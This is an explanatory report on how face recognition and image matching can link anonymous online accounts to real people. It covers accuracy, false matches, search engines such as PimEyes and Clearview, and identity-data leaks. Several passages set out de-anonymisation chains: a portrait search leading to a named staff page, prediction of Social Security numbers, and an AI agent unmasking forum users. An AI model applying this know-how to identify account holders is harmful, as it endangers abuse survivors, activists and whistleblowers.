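# Identifying anonymous online accounts through face recognition and image matching, and how far masking protects

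## How can a picture connect an anonymous account to a person?

An anonymous account does not show its holder's real name, though it may use a pseudonym. Pictures are one way for outsiders to identify the holder. A recognition program can compare a face in a posted photo with faces elsewhere on the web. If the account shows no face, a room or a tattoo may allow a similar comparison. Researchers use the term re-identification for linking data that carries no name to the person it comes from.

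Suppose someone complains about their employer from an account under a made-up name. In two years the account has posted three pictures: a desk with a laptop, a hand around a coffee cup, and a wet street. A stranger could name the holder only if something in those pictures also appeared somewhere else the stranger could find, and that second place led to a name. Face recognition can help with this indirectly, even though the account has never shown a face. How it helps is easier to follow once it is clear how a program compares two faces.

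### From a face to a number

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, divides facial recognition into detection, feature extraction and comparison. Detection only establishes whether an image contains a face, so a building owner can use it to count visitors without recognising them. For recognition, the software then crops the face, usually turns it upright, and shrinks it. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US science academies, gives typical sizes of 112 by 112 to 256 by 256 pixels, a small fraction of what a phone camera records. Images that small don't show skin pores or many of the small marks that a human examiner would look for.

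Next, a neural network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers called a face embedding, or template. Older programs built this list from measurements. One from the 1960s used 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, between points that a person had marked on the photo by hand. In current networks nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, although popular descriptions of face recognition still mention the distance between the eyes. Developers train the network on photos labelled by identity, from tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until it gives photos of the same person embeddings that are closer together than those of different people. The embedding should not depend on lighting, expression or head position, and should depend as little as possible on age. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, but the National Academies note that someone can, with some difficulty,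 turn an embedding back into a picture that resembles the face.

The comparison itself is simple arithmetic. In the set-up of *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on releasing such scores without giving away private information, each embedding is a vector e of length 1. The similarity score of two faces is the inner product of their vectors,

S = e₁ · e₂,

which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Two identical embeddings score 1, and the score drops as the angle widens. The squared distance between the vectors is 2 − 2S, so a program gets the same ranking whether it sorts faces by high score or by short distance.

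Developers of face recognition software choose their own scales for similarity scores, and the National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 19,000. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90 percent chance that two photos show the same person. A low score may mean that the photos show different people, or that they show one person but a camera was badly focused.

### Where to draw the line

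Somebody therefore has to set the match threshold, the score a comparison must reach before the system reports a match. Any threshold allows two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI models on pairs of faces, computes both rates at 201 thresholds between 0 and 1. As the threshold rises, the false match rate falls or stays the same, while the false non-match rate rises or stays the same.

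No threshold can eliminate both false matches and missed matches. Suppose two photos of one woman, taken ten years apart, score 0.55, while a photo of her and a photo of her sister score 0.60. With the threshold at 0.50, the system accepts both pairs, so it falsely matches the woman to her sister. At 0.70, it rejects both pairs, so it misses the match between the woman's own photos. At 0.58, it makes both errors, because it accepts the pair with the sister and rejects the pair showing the same woman.

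Operators usually set the match threshold according to the rate of false matches they can tolerate. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, used passport-style photos of about 2,000 people to set thresholds for four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they looked for the scores that gave one false match in 1,000 comparisons between different people, one in 10,000, and so on down to one in a million. A threshold set this way gives the expected error rate on similar photos, but may not on others.

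Which error matters more depends on who it affects. A phone's owner wants no stranger to unlock it and accepts sometimes having to try twice. Someone trying to identify an account's holder may well prefer a low threshold, since looking through twenty wrong faces takes only a few minutes. If they then settle on the wrong face, the mistake harms a person who only looks similar to the holder.

### One claimed identity, or a whole gallery

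Verification compares one image with one claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport. Identification compares one image, the probe, with a collection of images, the gallery. Naming the holder of an unknown account is normally identification. If the searcher already suspects a particular colleague and only wants confirmation, the task is verification, which is much easier.

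Identification differs from verification partly because every face in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to resemble the probe. Identification therefore needs a higher threshold for the same risk of a false match, as Edakoth and colleagues point out. The threshold has to rise only slowly as the gallery grows. The National Academies compare the top score among strangers to height, since the tallest of 10,000 people is taller than the tallest of 1,000, but not by much. Identical twins are an exception, because current algorithms cannot tell them apart and a large gallery contains many of them. Every rise in the threshold also loses some true matches, especially those based on poor photos.

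The larger difficulty is that the searcher seldom knows whether the person is in the gallery. *ScoreShield* separates closed-set identification, where the probe belongs to someone in the gallery, from open-set identification, where it may not. The nearest face is a reasonable answer in a closed set, but in an open set it belongs to somebody else if the right person is missing.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, used mugshots to show what happens when the person being searched for is not in the gallery. They ran each probe photo through ten separately trained copies of one model. When the person was in the gallery and the photo was good, all ten copies nearly always ranked the correct person first. When the person was absent, the ten copies produced about four different top matches on average, all wrong.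 The researchers propose using agreement among models to test whether the person is in the gallery, because a fixed threshold worked poorly. On heavily degraded probes, a threshold set on good photos recognised fewer than 2 percent of the people who were in the gallery.

The operator of an identification search chooses how many of the top matches to return and how similar an image must be to make the list, according to a test report on one such system by Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025). Police investigators commonly set no similarity threshold, so their search always returns a ranked list of candidates, even when the person they are looking for is not in the gallery. The National Academies put the false positive rate of the software alone in this arrangement at 100 percent, so the accuracy of the result depends on the human who reviews the list.

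### The chain behind every link

A correct match finds another picture of the same person. It can help identify them because gallery entries also include other information, such as a name or a web address. In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014) describe the general method of comparing records with names to records without names and looking for a feature they share. In their best-known experiment, that feature was the face, which linked pseudonymous dating profiles to Facebook photos under real names.

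Connecting an account to a person takes something in the account, a match for it somewhere else, and a name that goes with the match. The shared thing need not be a face, or even a picture. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used no images. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each had written. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly. These users were not hiding, and the researchers say most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. People usually have another account where a match might be found. *User Identity Linkage on Social Networks* (Senette, Siino and Tesconi, 2024), a review of methods for matching one person's accounts across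 platforms, cites a worldwide average of 7.2 social media accounts per user.

A direct link starts from a face shown on the account. The searcher crops the face, compares it against a gallery and reads the page where the best match appears. An indirect link starts from something else and may or may not involve a face later.

The invented account allows only the indirect kind. Suppose its holder also belongs to a forum for keyboard collectors, under another pseudonym, and has posted the same desk there. The forum profile has a small portrait but no name. A searcher who recognises the desk can run a face search on the portrait, which may lead to a staff page that names the holder on a company's website. The holder could then be identified through face recognition even though the account with the desk, the hand and the street never showed their face.

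Each extra step adds another possible error. Many people own the same desk, so the forum member may not be the account holder. In that case, even a correct face match gives the name of someone unconnected to the account. The method also fails if there is no second photo of the desk, no portrait of the forum member, or no place where that portrait appears with a name.

### Who searches, and what each can see

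The platform often needs no picture to connect an account to a person. Revealing Reality's *Abuse and anonymity* (2022), a study for the British government, distinguishes accounts that are anonymous only to other users from accounts that are also anonymous to the platform. Most are anonymous only to other users, since signing up usually takes an email address or a phone number, although some people in the study had entered false details. According to *Anonymity and identity shielding*, a position statement by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a few services also ask for a driver licence or passport, which shows both a name and a face.

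Police and prosecutors can search galleries that are closed to the public, such as mugshots. They can also ask the platform who holds an account, which requires no image matching. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (November 2026) describes a case that four social media users have brought against the US government. Bluesky, X and Meta had received grand jury subpoenas for identifying information about these users, who had criticised immigration enforcement. The ACLU, which sides with the users, calls this retaliation for political speech.

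A company that sells face searches has no such access and relies on what its software could collect from the open web. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) describes PimEyes, the best-known face search engine, which holds embeddings of billions of faces. A customer uploads one photo, ticks a few boxes and within seconds gets similar faces with links to the pages where they appear. PimEyes doesn't provide names, so the customer has to work out the name from those pages. In Germany, a subscription costs 32.90 euros a month and covers up to 75 searches a day.

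That customer is often a private person, who sees only the public side of an account but may know the target personally, as no company does. Obscurity protects an account much better against strangers than against people who know its holder. One woman told Revealing Reality that a former partner who was stalking her had found her online shop. Her artwork was the only identifying detail there, and the former partner knew her style. Someone who already had a particular person in mind could verify the match by eye, without software.

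### Who needs anonymity, and who misuses it

Survivors of domestic abuse use anonymous accounts so that former partners cannot find them. Sex workers use them to keep clients away from their families, and whistleblowers and political activists use them to avoid reprisals. Revealing Reality also interviewed a trans woman who had looked for support under a new name before she came out to her family.

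Others stay anonymous to do harm. eSafety reports that most of the complaints it receives about image-based abuse, which includes sexual extortion, concern anonymous accounts, and that most of its investigations into child sexual abuse material involve people who posted it anonymously. Victims have reason to want these people identified, but a search engine cannot distinguish a query by a woman trying to identify her blackmailer from one by a stalker.

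Whether anonymity causes abuse is harder to establish. Revealing Reality found the earlier research mixed, and some of the abusers it interviewed had posted under their real names until platforms banned them. With 23 users and a dozen experts, the study was too small to show how common any of this is. Most of those who benefited from anonymity said they wanted to stay hidden from other users but would accept the platform knowing who they were. A face search engine open to any subscriber threatens the protection they wanted, because it lets other users look for a name without going through the platform.

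## How well does face search link accounts, and how often is it wrong?

Acquisti and colleagues first presented their dating-profile experiment in 2011, when face recognition was much weaker than it is now. It is still the best-known attempt to count how many pseudonymous accounts can be linked to real names by face. The count relied on human judgement because there was no way to look up the correct matches, and better software has not solved that problem.

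### Dating profiles against Facebook photos

The researchers searched one of the most popular dating sites in the United States and found 5,818 profiles of people living in the urban area of one North American city. The profiles contained no real names, phone numbers or addresses, but most had a photo. PittPatt, a commercial face recognition program, detected a face in 4,959 of them, and the researchers used these as the probes.

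The gallery came from Facebook, where most people had signed up under their real names. Without logging in, the researchers used a search engine to find 277,978 profiles that seemed to be from the city, and downloaded the name and main photo from each. PittPatt found 110,984 faces, in a little over a third of the profiles.

The program then compared every dating face with every Facebook face, which took about 15 hours on four rented processor cores. Its scores ran from −1.5 for a sure non-match to 20 for a sure match, and a 20 usually meant that somebody had used the same photo on both sites. A person needs about 14 seconds to judge one pair, so comparing them all by eye would have taken almost 2 million hours.

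For each dating profile, the researchers asked at least five graders whether its photo and the highest-scoring Facebook face showed the same person. They mixed in test pairs with known answers and discarded the work of any grader who got one wrong. At least two thirds of the graders called the pair a definite or likely match for 369 of the 5,818 profiles (6.3 percent), and a simple majority did so for 610 (10.5 percent). Excluding the 859 profiles in which PittPatt found no face, the shares were 7.4 and 12.3 percent.

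Nobody knows how many of these matches were right. In a face recognition test, the testers normally know beforehand which photos show the same person. Here the members were hiding their names, so graders voted on the matches instead, and they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

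The one-in-ten figure could be too high because graders may have accepted lookalikes. PittPatt had picked the most similar of 110,984 faces for them, so even a wrong candidate could look convincing. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers had only one photo per Facebook user and checked only the top candidate, so they missed anyone whose real profile ranked second. Some dating site members had no Facebook account, or had one that the search engine did not turn up, and no software could have found them. The figure therefore depends on the overlap between the two sites as well as the quality of the software, and should not be read as PittPatt's accuracy.

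### From a webcam to a Social Security number

For their second experiment, Acquisti and colleagues needed people who could confirm or deny a match. Over two weekdays they invited passers-by in a college building to have three webcam pictures taken, and 93 took part. While each participant filled in a survey, the software searched photos from the college's Facebook network.

Participants saw the best candidates on a survey page, and 33.3 percent recognised themselves. Afterwards the researchers repeated the search with a larger gallery of 353,234 faces, and three graders examined the ten best candidates for each participant. All three agreed on a match for 29 participants (31.18 percent). The two results are close, which gives some reason to trust graders' votes, but the task was easier than with the dating profiles because the webcam pictures were fresh and mostly frontal, and the gallery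 held many photos of some of the students. The software found one participant in a picture that a friend had uploaded, although he had said that his privacy settings would keep him from being found.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested what else a stranger could learn after a match. They collected interests, birth dates and home towns from the matched Facebook profiles. They then used the dates and places in an existing algorithm to predict US Social Security numbers, which Americans use to prove their identity to banks and employers. Eighteen of the 29 identified people answered a follow-up survey. On average, the researchers got 3.72 of 5 interests right per person. They got the first five digits of the Social Security number right for 3 of the 18 people with two attempts, and for 5 with four attempts. Random guessing would succeed in two attempts about 0.0028 percent of the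 time, a difference far too large to be luck, even though the sample was small.

### How good the software has become

The main public tests of face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs developers' algorithms on photos the developers never see. In a 2019 report, NIST found that with good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithms ranked the wrong face first in about 0.1 percent of searches where the right person was in the gallery. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported similar accuracy in 2023, 99.88 percent on mugshots for the developer Idemia. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had again come first with a gallery of 12 million, but it gave no error rates.

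Accuracy in comparing pairs of mugshots has little room left to improve. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk from the vendor ROC, found it largely unchanged over three years. Klare wondered how many of the remaining errors came from identical twins, bad photos or mistakes in NIST's own labels. If the best algorithms all give the same answer and it contradicts the label, the label may be wrong.

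The bigger gains have come on difficult pictures, which matter more for social media. Klare reports that several algorithms can now match a frontal mugshot to a side view, ranking the right person first about 95 percent of the time in a gallery of 1.6 million. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The share of people missed fell from 24 to 3 percent in a sports arena and from 26 to 1 percent in a public space.

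The hardest material was news footage of celebrities, which often showed them from the side, and the gallery photos were just as uncontrolled. Misses fell from 62 percent to 20 percent, with only 935 people in the gallery. Photos on a personal account are probably more like these images than like mugshots, although a selfie taken straight on in good light can be nearly as useful as a passport photo.

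Grother (2026), one of the scientists behind the NIST tests, says in the talk *Face Recognition* that a search can be expected to succeed every time when the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, their photo there is not too old, and the photo being searched is unmanipulated and reasonably clear. Grother tested this by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms ranked that portrait first, with a high score, for pictures as different as a full side view from 2014 and a driving licence photo from 2021. A few other pictures caused trouble, including one for which the portrait did not reach the top 50.

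Age reduces accuracy most for people first photographed as children. In a NIST test on border photos, an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose gallery photos had been taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Recognition worked best for people between 30 and 60. An old school photo is therefore less reliable for finding an adult's account than a staff portrait from five years ago.

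### What the search engines hold

Commercial galleries are much larger than NIST's. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to law enforcement agencies, told the trade site Biometric Update in 2024 that it had reached 50 billion images (*Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). The site's more recent profile, *Clearview AI*, puts the collection at more than 70 billion. These are counts of images, and one person may appear in hundreds.

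Comparing a probe with every face in a large database would be slow. Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search* describes a patent application for an index of face embeddings "at above-billion scale". Such indexes usually group similar embeddings in advance, so a search examines only the groups nearest the probe and can miss a true match in another group.

PimEyes is smaller, and there is less certainty about what it holds. *Face Recognition for the Masses*, an older article, reported a gallery of more than 900 million faces and said the company claimed about 90 percent accuracy. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces* reports that by 2025 the company was referring to 3.5 billion "photographic indexes". PimEyes maintains that these indexes describe general features of an image, such as shapes, colours and contrast, and are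 not biometric data. It gives this as a reason its results cannot be 100 percent accurate. Köver, however, describes the gallery as embeddings of faces. The dispute has legal consequences, so PimEyes has an interest in its outcome. The company also argues that processing biometric data for billions of people would take as much energy as a small city, but this is hard to reconcile with Clearview's business.

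The 90 percent claim means little unless we know what was counted. It could be the share of results that show the right person, or the share of people for whom the engine finds anything at all. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either company's complete service in which the testers knew the right answers. NIST has tested Clearview's algorithm, but on galleries of official photos. A test of the service would also have to measure what the company has collected, so the testers would need volunteers who know where on the web their faces appear.

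Without such tests, the evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public (2023) showed the results of one PimEyes search, and some of the hits were unrelated people. Blackburn (2025), a US senator's letter to PimEyes, cites a report that activists had used the engine to identify at least 20 immigration officers, some with partly covered faces. These identifications show that the engine can work on difficult pictures, but calculating an accuracy rate would also require the number of failed and mistaken searches.

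### Glasses, and searches that continue after the match

Acquisti and colleagues also built a phone app that photographed a person and displayed a predicted name and Social Security number over the face. Camera glasses would make this less noticeable. Google banned face recognition apps from its Glass headset in 2013, and within a year the developers of NameTag, an app that identified people from online profiles, including dating profiles, were pressing Google to lift the ban. In 2024 two Harvard students demonstrated a system that combined Meta's camera glasses with PimEyes. PimEyes already sold access to a gallery of faces, so the students did not have to build one as Acquisti and colleagues had.

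Newer software can keep searching after it has found a face. Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts* summarises a WIRED report on InquiryIQ, a Clearview prototype that became public in September 2026. An investigator starts with a Clearview match. An AI agent then uses names, locations and other details to search the web for connected information, and organises what it finds. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, adds that the search could also cover the person's background and associates.

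A search usually starts with an anonymous account and looks for a name. InquiryIQ can instead start with a person's face and look for the aliases and accounts that person uses. An investigator could then connect someone photographed at a demonstration to an account that has never shown a face.

Clearview says that it is still testing the tool, has not released it to police, and would require a human to verify its output. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator reached a conclusion. Such a record would help a court or supervisor retrace the steps, but a wrong connection could still end up inside a convincing profile, as Gulf News points out. If the initial face match is wrong, the agent may collect accurate information about the wrong person, and the detail will make the result look better supported than it is. Even Lermen and colleagues' text-only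 agent, working on users who were not hiding, got about one name in ten wrong.

### One in a million, many times over

A very low false match rate can still produce many false matches if the software makes enough comparisons. With N comparisons between different people and a false match rate f, the expected number of false matches is

E = N × f.

Experiment 1 involved 4,959 × 110,984 comparisons, or about 550 million, nearly all between different people. If the software had reported every pair above a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million, about 550 of those pairs would have been false, compared with a total of 610 likely matches under the graders' looser rule. That rate would have been too high to identify people by score alone, and PittPatt was probably well short of the accuracy needed for a much lower rate without losing most of the true matches.

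The number of false matches for a single probe grows with the size of the gallery. At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing one probe with a billion faces gives about 1,000 false matches. The table shows the same calculation for the galleries already described, based on the companies' own unadjusted counts and an assumption of one face per image.

| Gallery | Faces | Expected false matches per probe at 1 in a million | At 1 in a billion |
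|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook faces in Experiment 1 | 110,984 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| NIST mugshot gallery | 12 million | 12 | 0.012 |
| PimEyes | 3.5 billion | 3,500 | 3.5 |
| Clearview AI | 70 billion | 70,000 | 70 |

The expected number needs no assumption that the comparisons are independent, only that f is the right average for the photos in question. Independence comes in when one asks how likely a probe is to produce at least one false match. If every comparison is a separate draw, that probability is

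P = 1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to 1 − e^(−Nf) when f is small. For a dating member who was not among the Facebook faces, Nf is 0.11 and P is about 10.5 percent. For a billion faces, P is practically 1.

Real comparisons are not independent, because a gallery may contain twenty photos of the same lookalike, and some faces resemble many more people than others do. False matches therefore cluster on certain probes. The average number per probe stays the same, but more probes than the formula predicts have no false matches, and the rest have more on average.

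The engine lists the highest-scoring matches first. If the gallery holds a good photo of the right person, it will usually be near the top, so a searcher does not normally have to read through 1,000 false matches. If the gallery has no photo of that person, every match is false. How far a searcher can trust a result therefore depends on how many account holders the gallery covers.

Suppose a face search returns the right name for 90 percent of people who are in its gallery, and a stranger's name for 10 percent of people who are not. If 500 of 1,000 account holders are in the gallery, the search returns 450 correct names and 50 wrong ones, so 90 percent of the names are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are in the gallery, it returns 45 correct names and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the names are wrong, even though the searcher sees the same kind of result. This example ignores cases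 where a stranger ranks above a person who is in the gallery.

Any threshold high enough to exclude strangers also excludes some true matches. In NIST's 2019 report, for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. That share is likely to be larger for social media photos, since it rises as image quality falls.

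It is also unclear what threshold to set for a billion faces. To expect only one false match per search, an operator needs a false match rate of one in a billion. Klare complains that the usual tests of face pairs stop at one in a million, and wants them extended to one in 10 million and one in 100 million, but admits that this would take a great deal of data. Even one in 100 million is ten times the rate the operator needs. Labelling mistakes also distort measurements at such low rates, because one person enrolled under two names looks like a false match between strangers.

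### Lookalikes and unequal error rates

Close relatives are the most obvious lookalikes. About 0.7 percent of people in the United States have an identical twin, by Grother's figures, and the rate of identical twin births has risen by half since 1980. A gallery covering much of the population would contain millions of identical twins. Non-twin siblings can also produce high scores. A match to a sibling may be nearly as revealing as a match to the anonymous account holder, since it gives the searcher a family name.

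Some unrelated people also look more alike than others, and the software's error rates vary with sex, age and region of birth. In Grother's results, one algorithm compared men aged 20 to 35 using the same threshold worldwide. It made a false match in about one in 24,000 comparisons between two men born in Poland and about one in 1,550 between two men born in Ghana, some fifteen times as often. When one man was from Poland and the other from Ghana, the rate was one in a million or lower.

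An operator who sets the threshold on photos of Polish men will thus get many more false matches than intended on photos of Ghanaian men. The men at risk of being falsely matched are mostly from the same region of birth as the person in the probe photo, so the wrong candidate will often fit what else the searcher knows about the account holder's background.

The gap can be wider when an algorithm searches a whole gallery. Grother compares many search algorithms, each set to give a false match in one out of 500 searches overall for people who were not in the gallery. The rates for specific groups include one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for eastern European men. Algorithms differ a good deal in this respect, so the figures for one product do not apply to another. PimEyes and Clearview do not have to tell their customers how their error rates vary between groups.

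Poor pictures cause further errors. Grother reports that very small faces, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can get high match scores against strangers because they are unlike the images the network can handle. Turning the head away from the camera also makes both missed matches and false matches more likely. A search on a face in the background of a posted photo may therefore miss the right person and return someone else.

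### When police treat a lead as an answer

Vendors respond to such figures by saying that a match is only a lead, which a human must check. In Clearview's procedure, as Grother describes it, the software first searches with a high threshold and may return nothing. The investigator can then lower the threshold, receive one or two candidates, compare the faces by eye, and look for other information about each candidate. If everyone did this carefully, a false match would lead to little more than a brief look at an innocent person's record.

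Police have not always used face search carefully. Grother cites two cases, in Michigan and New Jersey, in which officers arrested the wrong man after a face search. CaraComp's *Facial St. Louis Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition, reports that in a more recent St. Louis case, a man spent about 17 months in jail after software matched him to a blurry image from a train system's security camera. A lawsuit over the case alleges that nobody properly checked the match.

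An error can also do harm without an arrest. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* mentions search results that showed a different man and his family, whose pictures were then linked to the wrong name in internal databases of the US Department of Homeland Security. Hom and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission found that a system the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used in its shops had produced thousands of false matches.

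These cases show that the human check can fail, but not how often. Clearview alone counted 2 million police searches by 2024, and the known wrongful arrests are very few by comparison. But a wrongful arrest becomes known only when someone discovers the mistake and makes it public. There is no record for private searches. Someone who uses PimEyes to name an account holder and gets the wrong person may never find out.

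Research on how well people compare faces gives little support for relying on human reviewers to catch wrong matches. Grother summarises a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues that tested several groups on difficult pairs of photos. Forensic face examiners, less specialised reviewers and "super-recognisers", people unusually good with faces, did about equally well on average. Scores within each group varied widely, from perfect to much lower, so a job title is a poor guide to whether a particular person can do the check.

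Grother concludes that software is now far better than humans at comparing strangers, especially when the human is tired, untrained, hurried or unfamiliar with the group of people in the photos. This weakens the vendors' reply, because the reviewer is supposed to catch the errors of a program that is better at the task, and sees only the strangers whom the program found most similar. The reviewer may therefore repeat the program's mistake.

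People are better at recognizing faces they know well, so a former partner looking through search results is less likely than a paid investigator to pick the wrong face. People can also be good at ruling someone out, for example by noticing a mole that is clear in one picture and absent in the other. A stranger has to rely on evidence other than the face, such as whether the candidate lives in the right city or was at work when the account holder was posting from a beach. That evidence helps most when it could prove the match wrong. Living in the same city as the account holder is weak support if thousands of other people in the gallery live there too.

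## How can an account that never showed a face be tied to one?

A face search needs an image of a face, and many anonymous accounts never post one. The platform may still have one on file from an age check. Friends or strangers may have photographed the account holder, and the account's own pictures may show a body, a hand or a tattoo. Dating companies already compare faces across accounts on a large scale, but the evidence for recognizing people without seeing their faces comes mostly from laboratory tests and a handful of criminal cases.

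### Faces the platform holds but does not display

Many platforms now ask for a video selfie or an identity document to check a user's age or confirm that the user is a real person. Other users never see these images. The company can therefore have a clear frontal picture of an account's holder even if the account has never shown a face publicly.

Some of these checks involve only one account. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes how Facebook and Instagram users who have lost access can record a video selfie, which Meta compares with their profile's photos. This verification cannot work if the profile has never shown a face.

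Dating apps also compare faces across accounts. According to Tinder's *Face Check scan*, the software turns a video selfie into a map of the face, and then into a "FaceVector", which serves as a face embedding. Tinder compares it with the FaceVectors of other accounts to check whether another profile uses the same face. The comparison needs no name, email address or phone number. It should not need a clear profile photo either, because the selfie supplies the face.

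The check became compulsory for new Tinder users in October 2025, as Greig reports in *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (2026), although Tinder is introducing it only where local rules permit. The app has about 50 million users a month. Its owner, Match Group, told congressional investigators that trials had cut contact with scam accounts by 70 percent in the United States. That figure doesn't show how often the software finds a person's second account or links two strangers. The gallery may hold millions of faces, so the company would need a very strict threshold, or some other check on the results, to avoid linking strangers.

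Hinge's *Mandatory Liveness, Photo Verification, and Duplicate Account Detection* describes the same system on another Match Group app, with slightly different storage periods.

| Data | Tinder | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Video selfie | Deleted promptly after the check | Deleted promptly after the check |
| Face map and FaceVector | Life of the account, then up to 30 days | Life of the account, then up to 30 days |
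| Still images from the selfie | Two, for 90 days after closure or one year after a ban | Three, for 90 days after closure or up to the length of a ban |

Both companies reserve the right to keep the face map and FaceVector longer if the law or the safety of the service requires it. Match Group's apps may share the data with one another, for example to recognise a banned user, and may pass it to service providers. Where the scan is compulsory, users can delete their face data only by deleting their account. Other customers cannot search these files, so a stalker or an employer cannot use them unless somebody leaks them.

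### What leaked from Discord and Tea

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that someone had broken into the systems of a customer service contractor. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the breach may have exposed photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. The intruder may also have obtained names, usernames, email addresses and IP addresses.

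An identity document shows a face and a legal name, and a support request from the same person shows the username, so anyone holding both can identify the account's owner without a face search. Discord had both together because it handled identity documents through its general support system, a practice it has since stopped, according to *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*, an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

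The size of the leak remains in dispute. Discord's own count is 70,000 people whose documents may have been exposed. The attackers claimed more than 2 million photos of identity documents, according to SecurityWeek. BeyondMachines (2025) reports their claim in more detail, as 2.1 million documents and 8.4 million support tickets, which Discord rejected as exaggeration by people trying to extort money. The contractor, 5CA, denied that anyone had compromised its systems.

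Discord has since begun requiring software that estimates age from a face to run entirely on the user's device, so that neither Discord nor a contractor receives the video. Contractors still process identity documents, but Discord says that they delete them after reading the age and cannot connect them to an account. In January 2026 Discord tested a contractor called Persona in Britain, then dropped it because its face check did not run on the device. Biometric Update quotes Discord as saying that all data from the test was deleted once verification was complete, while Fortune (2026) reports that storage could last up to seven days. The two statements may be compatible, but users cannot check either.

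Tea, an app on which women anonymously discuss men they have dated, asked new members for a selfie to verify their identity. In July 2025 it leaked about 72,000 images. Fortune's *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that about 13,000 were verification selfies, some of which also showed an identity document, and about 59,000 were pictures from posts, comments and messages. Tea said that the leak affected only women who had joined before February 2024 and included no email addresses or phone numbers. It later found that outsiders had also accessed some private messages, and a security researcher said that users had discussed phone numbers in messages that could be accessed.

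A leaked selfie shows that a woman joined Tea, but not which posts she wrote. Messages can link her to those posts, and so can the location data that many of the photos carried, according to Willison in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*. The leak happened because a storage folder was left unprotected, so the women's anonymity had depended on a setting they could not see.

Companies that check documents for many clients hold much larger collections. In September 2026 a criminal marketplace offered what it said were 153 million scans of US and Canadian driver's licences. *Identity Verification Is Broken* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the sellers also claimed to have more than 10 million other identity cards and more than 3 million travel documents. The verification company IDScan then confirmed a breach without saying how many people it affected (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms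 breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). If the sellers' count is right, someone could turn the scans into a gallery in which every face comes with a legal name, unlike PimEyes, which has many more faces but no names of its own.

These leaks exposed faces and documents on a large scale, but nobody seems to have counted how many anonymous accounts anyone identified with them.

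### The photos that searchers upload

A face can also end up in a company's files because someone else was looking for it. ClarityCheck, a lookup service, invites customers to upload a photo to find out who is in it. In August 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler described an online collection of its images that needed no password. He counted about 9.04 million files, totalling 450.2 gigabytes, according to Information Security Buzz. Most were in folders labelled "faces" and "profiles", and some were pictures of children.

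The nine million files may show fewer than nine million people, since one person may appear in several of them. Nobody knows how long the store was open before Fowler found it. Some of the files he found were older than 14 days, which is how long ClarityCheck says it keeps uploads. He found no evidence that anyone had misused the images, but he had no access logs to show whether anyone had downloaded them.

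ClarityCheck objected to the words "publicly exposed" because search engines did not list the store's address. Fowler had found the address in the code of the company's website, where anyone who read the code could have found it too. *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the company ignored earlier warnings from Fowler and restricted access only after WIRED contacted it in July.

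The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* notes that many of the people pictured may never have used ClarityCheck. 9to5Mac's *ClarityCheck people-finder left millions of face photos exposed, likely without their knowledge* adds that most of them probably didn't know anyone had uploaded their photos. The exposed photos were probes, the images submitted for a face search, so each one shows that somebody wanted to know who a person was. WIRED also found that anyone could edit certain ClarityCheck web addresses, enter a name, and see possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. The reports describe this as a separate fault and give no known connection between the contact details and the photos.

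ClarityCheck says it does not use face recognition. Arntz explains that an ordinary image search looks for the same or similar pictures instead of comparing faces. The difference affects what ClarityCheck can find, but it does little to protect the people whose photos were in the store, since anyone who copied the photos could run them through a face search engine.

### Pictures taken by other people

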